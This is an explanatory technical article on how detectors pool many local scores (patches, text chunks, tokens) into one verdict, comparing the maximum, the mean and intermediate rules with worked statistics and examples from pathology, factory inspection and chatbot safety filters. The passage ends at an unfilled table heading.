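# Combining many local scores into one verdict on a long document, image or transcript

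## The task: many local scores, one decision

Pooling, or aggregation, is the step in which an automatic detector combines many judgments about small parts of an input into one judgment about the whole. A program that looks for cancer in a scanned tissue slide examines thousands of small squares, then must give one answer for the whole slide. A filter that looks for dangerous requests in a long chatbot conversation must do the same with text.

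A *piece* is any unit that gets its own *local score*, such as an image patch, a chunk of text, a single token (a word or word fragment, the unit language models read), or one action in an AI agent's log. A higher local score means the piece is more suspicious. The *pooling rule* is the function that takes all the local scores of one input and returns one score. If the pooled score exceeds a *threshold*, the detector flags the input.

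The two simplest pooling rules are to take the highest local score or the average. Which of two documents looks more suspicious can depend on the rule, and the choice of rule depends on what the detector is supposed to find.

### Why detectors work in pieces

Some inputs are too large for a model to process at once. Matzko, Kucukgoz and colleagues (2026) note in *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* that a scanned pathology slide can take up several gigabytes. Such images typically exceed the memory of the graphics processors used to train the models, according to *PathBench-MIL* (2025). Text can also be too long. MacBERT, the language model in the document-sorting system *CORTEX* (2026), processes 512 tokens at a time.

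Newer language models can read far more than that, but cost is an obstacle. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied ways to screen requests to Google's Gemini models for cyberattacks. Some of their test prompts ran to about a million tokens. Having a second, comparably capable model read every request could double the cost. Their cheaper detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on the internal activations that Gemini computes anyway. A simple probe produces one score per token, so a million-token prompt produces a million local scores that have to be combined.

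The evidence may also occupy a tiny part of the input. In cytology, the study of individual cells, often fewer than 1% of the patches in a positive slide show the disease, according to *SLAM-AGS* (Acerbis, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built artificial slides of 1,000 cell images each and reduced the share of abnormal cells from 10% to 0.5%, or from 100 cells to five. Their best method's F1 score, which combines the share of positives caught with the share of alarms that are right, fell from 97.1 to 66.4 out of 100. Yet the 400 cells the method ranked as most suspicious included 62% to 65% of the abnormal ones at every concentration (chance would give 40%). The local ranking had barely changed, and Acerbis and colleagues attribute the loss to the step that combines the pieces. Each test had only six slides, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

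Some detectors must act before the input is complete. A filter that judges a chatbot's finished answer has to wait for all of it, but *SentGuard* (2026), which checks sentence by sentence, reached its first "unsafe" verdict after 5% to 27% of the answer, depending on the benchmark. The token-by-token monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) needed the first 18% on average.

### From input to verdict

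The first step is to split the document into windows. *CORTEX* uses 512-token windows that start 256 tokens apart, so neighboring windows overlap by half. A 5,000-token document yields 19 windows instead of the 10 it would yield without overlap. This takes more computation, but it ensures that any passage of up to 256 tokens fits whole inside at least one window. Without overlap, a cut may split the one sentence that matters. *CORTEX* also caps the number of windows and keeps those from the beginning of the document, so text after the cap never gets a score and cannot affect the verdict under any pooling rule.

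Piece size is a compromise. *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) reports that in long-document search, accuracy on the hardest inputs rose from about 53% to 74% as pieces grew from 128 to 1,024 tokens, because larger pieces preserve more of the surrounding context. But larger pieces also make it harder for a detector to notice one bad sentence, which is mixed with about a thousand harmless tokens before any pooling starts.

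Next, a trained classifier, a probe or a prompted language model scores each piece. The score may be a probability or a logit, which is the value before it is converted to a probability; a logit of zero corresponds to 50%. The choice affects the average, because logits stretch the differences between probabilities near 0 and 1, but not which piece scores highest.

Pooling follows. For local scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the two basic rules are

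$$S_{\max} = \max_i s_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i .$$

Search engines have used rules similar to both. *A Survey of Long-Document Retrieval in the PLM and LLM Era* (2025) describes a method by Dai and Callan that scores each passage of a document against the query and takes either the maximum or the sum. A single system may need two rules. *CORTEX* averages all windows when it classifies a text's relevance in time, but only the highest-scoring windows when it rates quality.

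The last step is to apply a threshold. The security filter in *Gate AI* (2026) takes the highest chunk probability in a prompt and compares it with a single threshold used for all prompts. Every prompt in the evaluation fit into one chunk, so the maximum was just that chunk's probability, and the published error rates don't measure how well the rule works on long prompts.

### When is the whole input positive?

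Labeling individual pieces takes a lot of work. A pathologist's report records that a slide contains cancer but rarely marks which patches do. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) uses about 50,000 ten-second sound recordings whose labels name the sounds but not when they occur. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) covers fabricated statements in chatbot answers, with one label for each whole answer and none for its tokens. Multiple-instance learning is the family of methods for training a detector when only the whole input has a label. Its literature calls the input a "bag" and each piece an "instance".

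Most of these methods rest on what Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, call the standard assumption. A negative input contains only negative pieces, and a positive input contains at least one positive piece, a "witness". Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, write this as

$$Y = \max_k y_k ,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if piece $k$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $Y$ is the label of the whole.

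The formula takes the maximum over *true* labels, but a detector has only noisy estimates of them, and the highest of many noisy estimates may be high by accident. The formula therefore doesn't prove that the maximum is the only correct rule for pooling a detector's scores.

Many properties don't fit the assumption. In an example from Carbonneau and colleagues, a program needs to find many cars, not just one, to recognize a traffic jam. A beach photo must contain both sand and water, because sand alone may be a desert and water alone may be the open sea. Conversations can work the same way. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary by themselves but mean something else after earlier signs of distress. A scorer that rates each message separately will miss these requests at any sensible threshold.

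Tone and authorship belong to the text as a whole. The detector of machine-written text in *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) averages a statistic over all the tokens, because the evidence is spread thinly across them and no single token settles who wrote the text. Evidence of a legal document's type is also spread through the text. *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks* (2025) found that as few as 20 randomly chosen chunks were enough for a useful classification, with some loss of accuracy. But if only one of a contract's 200 chunks contains a threat, a random sample of 20 will miss it 90% of the time.

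Two invented documents of ten pieces each show how much hangs on this.

| | Local scores | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | nine at 0.05, one at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Document B | ten at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The maximum ranks A first and the mean ranks B first. If the detector is meant to find a leaked password or instructions for a weapon, A is the one to check, because one such piece is enough, whatever the other nine contain. If the question is whether a machine wrote the text, B is the better candidate, because it leans the same way throughout while A has one odd paragraph. Changing the threshold doesn't change either ranking. Under the mean, any threshold low enough to flag A also flags B, and under the maximum, any threshold low enough to flag B also flags A.

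### Pooling scores or pooling features

The example reduces each piece to one number before pooling. But a neural network usually describes a piece by a *feature vector*, a long list of numbers, before scoring it. To keep more information, the pooling rule can combine these vectors coordinate by coordinate, and a single classifier can then score the result. Ilse and colleagues call score pooling the instance-level approach and feature pooling the embedding-level approach. According to *MambaMIL+* (2025), feature pooling is now the mainstream in pathology slide analysis because it has performed better.

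With a linear classifier and the mean, the distinction vanishes. For weights $w$ and feature vectors $x_i$,

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w \cdot x_i ,$$

so scoring the average is the same as averaging the scores. The two designs part ways once the classifier is nonlinear or the rule is the maximum. Ilse and colleagues consider the mean a plainly bad way to combine scores but think it can work on feature vectors, where a further network still gets to interpret the average.

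Taking the maximum over feature vectors keeps the largest value of each coordinate, whichever piece it comes from, so the resulting vector may not describe any real piece. In *Lost in a Single Vector*, this rule scored a perfect 100 at finding a passkey hidden in documents of more than 4,000 tokens, but on questions about long narratives it scored 26.65, compared with 65.01 for the mean.

One practical advantage of score pooling is that the highest local score shows a human reviewer which piece set off the alarm. Attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights come from a trained function, gives feature pooling some of the same advantage.

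### Measuring the errors

*Sensitivity*, or the true positive rate, is the share of truly positive inputs that the detector flags. The remainder is the miss rate. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither alone is enough to judge a detector.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive input scores higher than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It needs no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing pooling rules whose scores use different scales. But it summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

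A detector's alarms become less reliable as positives become rarer, as a medical contest shows. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), eleven teams competed to detect early neoplasia, growth that is or may become cancer, in camera images of the lower esophagus. The winning entry had an AUROC of 0.920. At a threshold that caught 90% of the cases, 32% of its alarms were correct on the full test set, which had one positive image for every seven normal ones. With the same detector, only 3.5% were correct at one positive per hundred normal images, the ratio the organizers expect in real surveillance. Both figures imply that it flagged roughly a quarter of the normal images, which at the lower ratio means about 25 false alarms for each real case.

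Real cases can be much rarer than that. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 450 of those 500. With a false positive rate of 1% per message, it also flags about 10,000 harmless messages, so only 4% of its alarms are right. That share rises to 31% with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and to 82% with a rate of 0.01%. Two detectors with nearly the same AUROC may perform very differently at low false positive rates, which are the only rates at which anyone could run them.

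So the measure that matters for rare cases is *sensitivity at a fixed low false positive rate*, which is the share of real cases caught when the threshold is set to keep false alarms below, say, 0.1%. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for it in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, a paper on attacks that try to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data. Most earlier attacks, which researchers had judged by average accuracy, did poorly at false positive rates of 0.1% or less. Kramár and colleagues apply the same priority when they choose a threshold, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

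The threshold has to come from data other than the test set. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) points out that reading sensitivity off the test results at a false positive rate of exactly 0.1% assumes that someone knew the right threshold in advance. Its combined measure subtracts the relative overshoot of the target rate from sensitivity. A detector with a target of 0.1% and an actual rate of 0.2% loses 1 point, so its score is at most zero.

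A false positive rate also needs a unit, because the rate per piece and the rate per document can differ greatly. Carbonneau and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a detector wrongly marks 1% of the pieces in every negative input. Its accuracy on those pieces is 99%, but under the standard assumption every negative input becomes a false alarm.

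## The maximum and the mean: opposite errors as inputs grow

Real detectors' mistakes are more scattered than in the extreme case Carbonneau and colleagues describe, but taking the maximum still gives mistakes more chances to cause a false alarm in a long document. The mean has the opposite problem, because one marked piece barely moves the average of a long document, even when the mark is correct.

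We can use short calculations to show how quickly each problem grows. At first, we assume that the scores of harmless pieces are *independent*, meaning that one piece's score carries no information about another's.

### False alarms under the maximum

Let $a$ be the false positive rate per piece, which is the chance that a harmless piece scores above the threshold. Under the maximum, one such piece is enough to flag the document. A harmless document with $n$ pieces escapes only if all $n$ stay below the threshold, and for independent pieces the chance of that is $(1-a)^n$. The false positive rate per document is therefore

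$$A = 1-(1-a)^n .$$

With $a$ = 0.1%, the document rate is 1.0% for 10 pieces, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. At 10,000 pieces, nearly every harmless document triggers an alarm, although the detector's accuracy on individual pieces has not changed.

When $na$ is small, $A$ is close to $na$, so a document twice as long is about twice as likely to cause a false alarm. The curve flattens later because a document with three wrongly marked pieces still counts as one false alarm. At 1,000 pieces, documents average one wrongly marked piece each, but 37% have none and 26% have two or more.

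Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. A researcher who tests 20 useless drugs, each with a 5% chance of looking effective by luck, has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. *MultipleTesting.com*, a paper on a statistical tool for life scientists, gives the same formula for the "family-wise error rate", the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests.

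To keep $A$ at a chosen level, one can solve the formula for $a$:

$$a = 1-(1-A)^{1/n} .$$

This is the Šidák correction. The simpler Bonferroni correction is $a = A/n$. For 1,000 pieces and a document rate of 1%, Šidák allows a per-piece rate of 0.001005% and Bonferroni allows 0.001%, so the choice hardly matters in practice.

Their assumptions differ, though. Bonferroni needs only the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

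$$P\big(\max_i s_i > t\big) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i > t) = na .$$

That holds however the pieces depend on each other. The Šidák correction is exact for independent pieces. It is stricter than necessary if the scores tend to rise and fall together, and it allows too many false alarms if a high score in one place makes high scores elsewhere less likely.

Both corrections require a per-piece rate that is hard to measure. At a rate of one in 100,000, a designer needs about a million harmless pieces to see ten that exceed the threshold. A higher threshold also misses more of the real cases. How much higher it must be depends on how far harmless scores vary from their average.

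### How high the largest harmless score climbs

If harmless scores are independent and follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the largest of $n$ scores grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. More precisely, *Wiener Filters in Gaussian Mixture Signal Estimation with Infinity-Norm Error* (2014) states that the ratio of the largest score to $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ converges to 1 in probability as $n$ increases.

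A short proof in *On the Role of Channel Capacity in Learning Gaussian Mixture Models* (2022) shows where the square root comes from. For any positive number $\beta$, the quantity $e^{\beta \max_i s_i}$ is one of the terms in the sum $\sum_i e^{\beta s_i}$, so it can't be larger than the sum. For a standard normal score the expected value of $e^{\beta s}$ is $e^{\beta^2/2}$. Taking logarithms and expected values (Jensen's inequality allows the two to change places in the direction needed here) gives

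$$E\big[\max_i s_i\big] \le \frac{\ln n}{\beta} + \frac{\beta}{2} .$$

Setting $\beta = \sqrt{2\ln n}$ minimizes the right side, which then equals $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The proof never uses independence, so the bound also holds when the pieces depend on each other.

For realistic lengths the formula is somewhat too high. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives a correction term that lowers the expected maximum of 1,000 scores from 3.7 to about 3.3, and that of a million scores from 5.3 to about 4.9. A thousandfold increase in length therefore raises the expected largest harmless score by only 1.6 standard deviations. If the threshold stays fixed, the maximum's false alarms multiply quickly as inputs grow, but a modest increase in the threshold is enough to stop them.

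The maximum of normally distributed scores grows slowly because the normal distribution has very thin tails. If harmless scores instead follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected maximum nearly doubles, from about 7.5 for 1,000 scores to 14.4 for a million. The growth may be even worse for a detector that occasionally gives a harmless piece an extremely high score. Anyone using the normal formula to set a threshold for the maximum should first check how high real harmless pieces score.

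### Overlapping and correlated pieces

Pieces of one document are seldom independent. When windows overlap, as in *CORTEX*, a harmless passage that triggers a false alarm in one window will often trigger another in the next. A document with several false alarms still counts only once, so a 5,000-token document with 19 windows is falsely flagged less often than it would be if the windows were independent. If all the pieces were copies of each other, the document rate would be $a$, whatever the length.

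Between these extremes, suppose that every pair of pieces has the same correlation $c$. *The graph alignment problem* (2024) analyzes this case by splitting each score into a part that all pieces share and a part of its own. In the version with standard deviation 1,

$$s_i = \sqrt{c}\,\xi_0 + \sqrt{1-c}\,\xi_i ,$$

where $\xi_0, \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ are independent standard normal variables. The shared part might reflect an unusual topic that raises every score in the document a little. It comes out of the maximum unchanged:

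$$\max_i s_i = \sqrt{c}\,\xi_0 + \sqrt{1-c}\,\max_i \xi_i .$$

Only the last term grows with length, and the factor $\sqrt{1-c}$ shrinks it.

Correlation between pieces can greatly reduce false positives. With 1,000 pieces, a per-piece false positive rate of 0.1% and a correlation of 0.5, the document false positive rate is about 14%, compared with 63% for independent pieces. About 150 independent pieces would also give 14%. This equivalent number rises as the threshold gets stricter. At a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless documents, the same 1,000 pieces act like about 400 independent ones, because very high scores depend more on the part of each score that the pieces don't share.

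Geneticists face this problem when they test many neighboring DNA variants, and they have several formulas for an "effective number of tests". *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* describes some of them. They start from the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies along shared directions. One of the formulas is

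$$n_{\text{eff}} = 1+(n-1)\Big(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\lambda)}{n}\Big) .$$

*The heritable basis of gene–environment interactions in cardiometabolic traits* applied it to 14 environmental exposures and 11 traits. The exposures counted as 12.4 and the traits as 10.5, which reduced the number of tests from 308 to about 261.

For the 1,000 equally correlated pieces, this formula gives 750 and another from the comparison gives 501. The method in *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, which counts the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance, gives 800. All three are above the true equivalents of 150 and 400, so a threshold based on them would be safe but too strict. Plain Bonferroni with $n$ = 1,000 would be even stricter. According to *Overview of frequent pattern mining*, for genetic data, Bonferroni stays valid under any dependence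 but tends to be conservative when the correlations are strong.

### Dilution under the mean

The average of $n$ independent standard normal scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Multiplying the average by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the *standardized mean*, which has a standard normal distribution for harmless documents of any length, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them.

Now suppose that $k$ of the $n$ pieces contain real evidence, which raises each of their scores by $m$ standard deviations. The sum of the scores rises by $km$, the average by $km/n$, and the standardized mean by

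$$\frac{km}{n}\cdot\sqrt{n} = \frac{km}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

If $k$ stays the same while the document grows, this quantity shrinks, an effect called *dilution*. A single piece with a shift of 5, which would be obvious by itself, moves the standardized mean by 1.58 in a document of 10 pieces, by 0.5 in one of 100, and by 0.16 in one of 1,000. If Document A from the earlier example had 999 harmless pieces instead of nine, its mean would fall from 0.14 to 0.051, and even small differences between harmless documents would hide the suspicious piece.

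If the evidence makes up a fixed share $p$ of the document, so that $k = pn$, the shift is $pm\sqrt{n}$, which grows with length. Each extra piece adds a little evidence and noise, but the noise partly cancels. This is why a detector of machine-written text works better on long texts than on short ones.

If the threshold stays fixed as inputs get longer, the maximum produces more false alarms and the raw mean produces fewer. A harmless document of 100 pieces has a mean above 0.1 about 16% of the time, but with 1,000 pieces this happens only 0.08% of the time. The drop may look like good performance to anyone who counts only false alarms.

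### A thousand pieces, two kinds of evidence

For a fair comparison, both rules need the same false positive rate. Suppose a document has 1,000 independent pieces, each with a standard normal score when harmless, and the target is a 1% false positive rate per document. For the maximum, the Šidák correction gives a per-piece rate of 0.001005%, which corresponds to a threshold of 4.26. For the standardized mean, the threshold is 2.33.

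In the first case, one piece has a shift of 5, like a single leaked password in a long file. Its score exceeds the maximum's threshold of 4.26 whenever its noise is above −0.74, so the maximum catches about 77% of such documents. The standardized mean moves by only 0.16, so the mean catches 1.5%, barely more than the 1% of harmless documents it flags.

Next, let 200 pieces have a shift of 0.5 each. No single piece looks suspicious, since about 31% of harmless pieces score above 0.5. But the standardized mean moves by $200 \times 0.5/\sqrt{1000} = 3.16$, enough to catch 80% of these documents. The maximum catches about 2.5%, because a shift this small rarely pushes any of the 200 pieces above 4.26.

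The same calculation for other lengths, with both thresholds reset each time to keep false alarms at 1%, gives these shares of positive documents caught:

| Pieces | Maximum, one piece shifted by 5 | Mean, one piece shifted by 5 | Maximum, a fifth of pieces shifted by 0.5 | Mean, a fifth of pieces shifted by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 23% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 9.2% |
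| 1,000 | 77% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 1.1% | 2.9% | over 99.9% |

The maximum also slowly loses sensitivity to a single strong piece as the document grows, because its threshold has to rise. The mean already misses most of these cases when the document has ten pieces.

How many positive pieces does it take for the mean to become the better rule? The formula $km/\sqrt{n}$ suggests comparing $k$ with the square root of the length. In a document of 1,000 pieces the square root is about 32, and with shifts of 0.5 the mean needs about 147 positive pieces to catch half the cases. The maximum has its own condition. The largest of $k$ shifted scores is around $m+\sqrt{2\ln k}$, and it has to exceed the largest harmless score, so the maximum works well only if

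$$m > \sqrt{2\ln n}-\sqrt{2\ln k} .$$

With 10,000 pieces, a single positive piece needs a shift of about 4.3, but ten of them need only about 2.1 each.

Neither rule detects some kinds of evidence well. If 30 of 1,000 pieces have a shift of 2, the maximum catches about 31% of the documents and the mean about 33%. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (2010) studies this intermediate case for the related problem of detecting whether any of many coefficients in a statistical model differs from zero. It proves that, for a range of signal strengths, a test based on the maximum becomes powerless as the number of coefficients grows, while a test called higher criticism detects the signal almost every time. Higher criticism checks whether moderately high scores are more numerous than chance would explain. When the signal is spread over many more coefficients, a test that adds up evidence from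 all of them is enough.

Correlation between pieces harms the mean much more than the maximum. In the case of 200 weak pieces, the evidence raises the average score by only 0.1. Suppose that harmless documents' averages also differ by about 0.1, because some authors or topics push every score slightly up or down. A correlation of only 0.01 between pieces is enough to produce that spread. Averaging doesn't remove a shift that all the pieces share, so the mean's detection rate at a 1% false positive rate drops from 80% to about 8.5%. The maximum's detection rate for the single strong piece, 77%, hardly changes. The mean's high detection rates for long inputs are therefore an upper limit, which a detector can reach only if harmless documents have very similar averages.

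### Defects in images

Visual inspection is a natural test of these calculations. Factories photograph their products to find scratches, dents and missing parts. Because defects are rare and varied, most detectors learn only from pictures of flawless products. They then score each patch of a new picture by how far it departs from what they learned. The resulting grid of local scores is called an anomaly map.

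PatchCore, a widely used method, stores feature vectors of patches from flawless products and compares each new patch with them. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), a variant, defines the local score of a patch $u$ with feature vector $z(u)$ as the squared distance to the nearest vector $m$ in the stored set $\mathcal{M}$. In its simplest version, the score of the whole image is the highest of these:

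$$a(u) = \min_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \lVert z(u)-m\rVert^2, \qquad S_{\max} = \max_u a(u) .$$

Detectors that score a picture patch by patch usually give the whole picture the score of its worst patch. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *StructCore*, call this maximum the de facto standard. *Tailored Transformation Invariance for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) traces the argument for it to PaDiM, an earlier method whose creators thought that high patch scores were better evidence of a defect than an average distance between whole images. The 2025 paper adopts the maximum because it tends to work well, but concedes that it ignores how large the damaged area is and whether there is more than one. *GenAU* (2026) also takes the maximum of its anomaly map, then averages it with a language model's judgment of whether the item is normal or defective. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Anomaly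 Knowledge Excavation*, use the maximum because abnormal regions are often sparse and averaging over the whole picture can suppress them.

Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper-FSAD*, prove a condition under which the maximum separates a normal image from a defective one. In simplified form, suppose that every patch of the normal image lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of its matched stored patches. Its local scores are then at most $\epsilon^2/2$. If at least one patch of the defective image scores $\gamma$ or more, that image's maximum exceeds the normal image's by at least $\gamma-\epsilon^2/2$. This guarantee requires *every* patch of the normal image to match well, which becomes harder as the number of patches grows, so it is a geometric version of the false-alarm formula.

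*MADJEPA* (Stoian, Croitoru and colleagues, 2026) compares the maximum and the mean on medical images. Its detector learns only from healthy images. It hides some patches, predicts their features from the visible ones and maps the error. It then adds a second map showing where a smaller network fails to imitate a larger one. The researchers pooled these maps with each rule and left the rest of the detector unchanged. On 3,715 brain scans, most of them with tumors, the maximum reached an AUROC of 0.941 and the mean 0.914. On 1,997 images of lymph node tissue, the mean did better, with 0.820 against 0.783 for the maximum.

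The likely explanation is how much of the image the disease fills. A brain tumor is often a compact region in an otherwise normal scan. The tissue images are 256-by-256-pixel crops from much larger slides, and cancer may cover much of a crop. Stoian and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it agrees with the calculation for many weak pieces. If it is right, knowing that the task is to detect cancer in tissue isn't enough to choose a rule, because diseased patches may be rare in a whole slide but still be the majority in a small crop from it.

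Other medical methods use the mean without such a comparison. *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders* (2026), for example, scores an image by the mean of its error map.

Many methods described as taking the maximum do some averaging first. They blur the anomaly map, replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighborhood. This lowers the peak score of a lone noisy patch but preserves most of the peak score of a compact defect. On the brain scans, Stoian and colleagues raised the AUROC of the prediction-error map from 0.933 without blur to 0.944 with strong blur. Blur also makes neighboring values more alike, so the map behaves as if it had fewer independent values. Enlarging the map to the size of the image also makes neighboring values alike. Chae and colleagues use a 28 by 28 grid of patches for a 392 by 392 pixel image, so 784 patch scores become 153,664 pixel scores. A Bonferroni correction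 that counted pixels would be 196 times as strict as one that counted patches, though the enlarged map contains no new evidence.

Chae and colleagues think the maximum discards too much information. They left their detector's anomaly maps unchanged and added three measurements: how widely the scores spread, the average of the highest 1%, and how rough the map is. They learned the normal range of each measurement from flawless pictures, and raised a picture's score if a measurement fell outside that range. The average AUROC rose from 0.987 to 0.996 on MVTec AD, a collection of pictures of 15 kinds of products and materials, and from 0.976 to 0.984 on VisA, which covers 12 kinds of objects. In a separate test on MVTec AD, adding only the spread or only the average of the top 1% gave most of the improvement.

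Two details in their results complicate the case against the maximum. On VisA, the three measurements without the maximum averaged 0.975, no better than the maximum alone, and on one type of macaroni they scored 0.904 against its 0.943. The gain on VisA came from combining them with the maximum. Pictures of pills showed the largest improvement, from 0.937 to 0.991, with a detector that stored only 1% of the patches from flawless products. When it stored 10%, the maximum alone reached 0.994, slightly above the combined score of 0.992. With few stored patches, a harmless patch may have no good match and get a high score by accident, which the maximum can then make the score for the whole image. Storing more patches improved the local scores and fixed this problem without changing the pooling rule.

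The mean also did worse in a comparison on factory images, though this one pooled features instead of scores. On the MVTec LOCO AD collection, *UniSLAD* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.917 with a plain average and 0.931 with pooling that emphasizes high-response regions and dampens outliers. Nearly all of the gain came from logical defects, such as a missing or misplaced part, where the AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.916. For structural defects, such as scratches, it rose only from 0.941 to 0.944.

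Several recent methods avoid both extremes by averaging only the highest scores. Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *AnomalyDINO*, average the highest-scoring 1% of patches, so the verdict depends on the strongest evidence but not on one outlier. Their detector can work from a single flawless image, which makes accidental mismatches common. Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026), in *SubspaceAD*, also use 1%, and *Cross-Encoder Anchor Refinement for Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection* (2026) averages a chosen fraction of the highest pixels for the same reason. *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested three percentages in place of the maximum, and 1% worked best. *Panda* (2026), which looks for abnormalities in pelvic MRI scans, identifies noise in the maximum and dilution in the mean as problems. It scores each scan by the share of pixels above a level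 that only 5% of pixels in healthy scans exceed.

These experiments test only part of the theory because they hold the number of pieces constant. Stoian and colleagues resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which always gives 196 patches. A single threshold can then account for the false alarms expected from 196 patches, so the experiments don't show how false alarms increase as inputs grow. Text can't be resized this way, because shrinking a book to the length of an email would destroy the evidence.

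The comparisons also rely on AUROC, which is a weak guide to performance at any single threshold, including in factory inspection. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) set thresholds meant to flag at most 10% of normal images, and the actual rates were between 4.8% and 6.8%. One detector's AUROC averaged 0.974 and varied by only about 0.006 between training runs with different random starting points, but the share of defects it caught at its threshold ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. An AUROC difference of 0.01 between two pooling rules is therefore little help in predicting how many defects either one would catch on a production line.

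## Rules between the maximum and the mean

Many rules fall between the maximum and the mean. Several factory detectors, for example, average the highest 1% of patch scores. These rules differ in how much weight they give to lower-scoring pieces and in how the influence of a single high-scoring piece changes as the document grows.

### The formulas

The *top-k average* sorts the scores from highest to lowest, $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and averages the first $k$:

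$$S_{\text{top-}k} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)} .$$

The top-$k$ average is the maximum when $k=1$ and the mean when $k=n$. In the opening example, Document A has one piece at 0.95 and nine at 0.05, and Document B has ten at 0.30. The top-3 average is 0.35 for A and 0.30 for B. A still ranks first, but only narrowly, because its average includes two harmless pieces. If $k$ is fixed, the strongest piece keeps a weight of $1/k$ however long the document gets. If $k$ is a percentage of the pieces, that weight shrinks as the document grows. The top 1% of 10,000 pieces is 100 pieces, and a single 0.95 among scores of 0.05 raises their average only to 0.059.

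The *maximum of rolling means* averages every run of $w$ neighboring pieces and keeps the highest average:

$$S_{\text{roll}} = \max_j \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=j}^{j+w-1} s_i .$$

The rolling rule suits evidence that fills a continuous passage. If a document has three adjacent pieces that score 0.95 and the rest score 0.05, both the rolling rule with $w=3$ and the top-3 average give 0.95. If the three pieces are far apart, the top-3 average is still 0.95, but the rolling rule gives 0.35.

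The *softmax-weighted mean* gives higher scores exponentially more weight:

$$S_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}} .$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the rule favors high scores. Near zero the rule approaches the maximum, and at very high temperatures it approaches the mean. A piece that scores $d$ above the others weighs as much as $e^{d/\tau}$ of them. With $\tau=0.1$, the strong piece in A weighs as much as about 8,100 harmless pieces, so harmless pieces dilute the score only when there are very many of them. With $\tau=1$, it weighs as much as only 2.5, and A scores 0.24, less than B.

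*Linear softmax* uses each score as its own weight, so it needs no temperature:

$$S_{\text{lin}} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\sum_i s_i} .$$

This rule gives A 0.66 and B 0.30. Its odd flaw is that higher local scores can lower the pooled score. If the scores of A's nine harmless pieces rise from 0.05 to 0.15, the pooled score falls from 0.66 to 0.48.

*Log-sum-exp*, or the smoothed maximum, never does that. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Multi-instance Deep AUC Maximization with Stochastic Pooling*, define it as

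$$S_{\text{lse}} = \tau \ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}\Big) .$$

Log-mean-exp, $\tau\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}\right)$, moves from the maximum of the $n$ local scores $s_i$ to their mean as $\tau$ rises. Its value lies between the maximum and the maximum minus $\tau\ln n$, so the score from a single strong piece falls a little each time the document doubles in length. Some versions leave out the $1/n$, which adds $\tau\ln n$ to the score of a long harmless document and shifts the risk from misses to false alarms.

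*Noisy-OR* treats each local score as the probability that the piece is positive, and computes the chance that at least one is:

$$S_{\text{or}} = 1-\prod_i (1-s_i) .$$

This is exactly right if the pieces are independent and the probabilities are accurate. But few detectors give harmless pieces scores close enough to zero. Ten harmless pieces at 0.05 produce a pooled score of 0.40, and a hundred produce 0.99. Documents A and B both get 0.97. The rule doesn't behave like a maximum because $-\ln(1-S_{\text{or}})$ is the sum of $-\ln(1-s_i)$ over all the pieces, so many small scores can add up to as much as one large one.

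The last column of the table shows what happens to A if it has 999 harmless pieces instead of nine.

| Rule | Document A | Document B | A with 999 harmless pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
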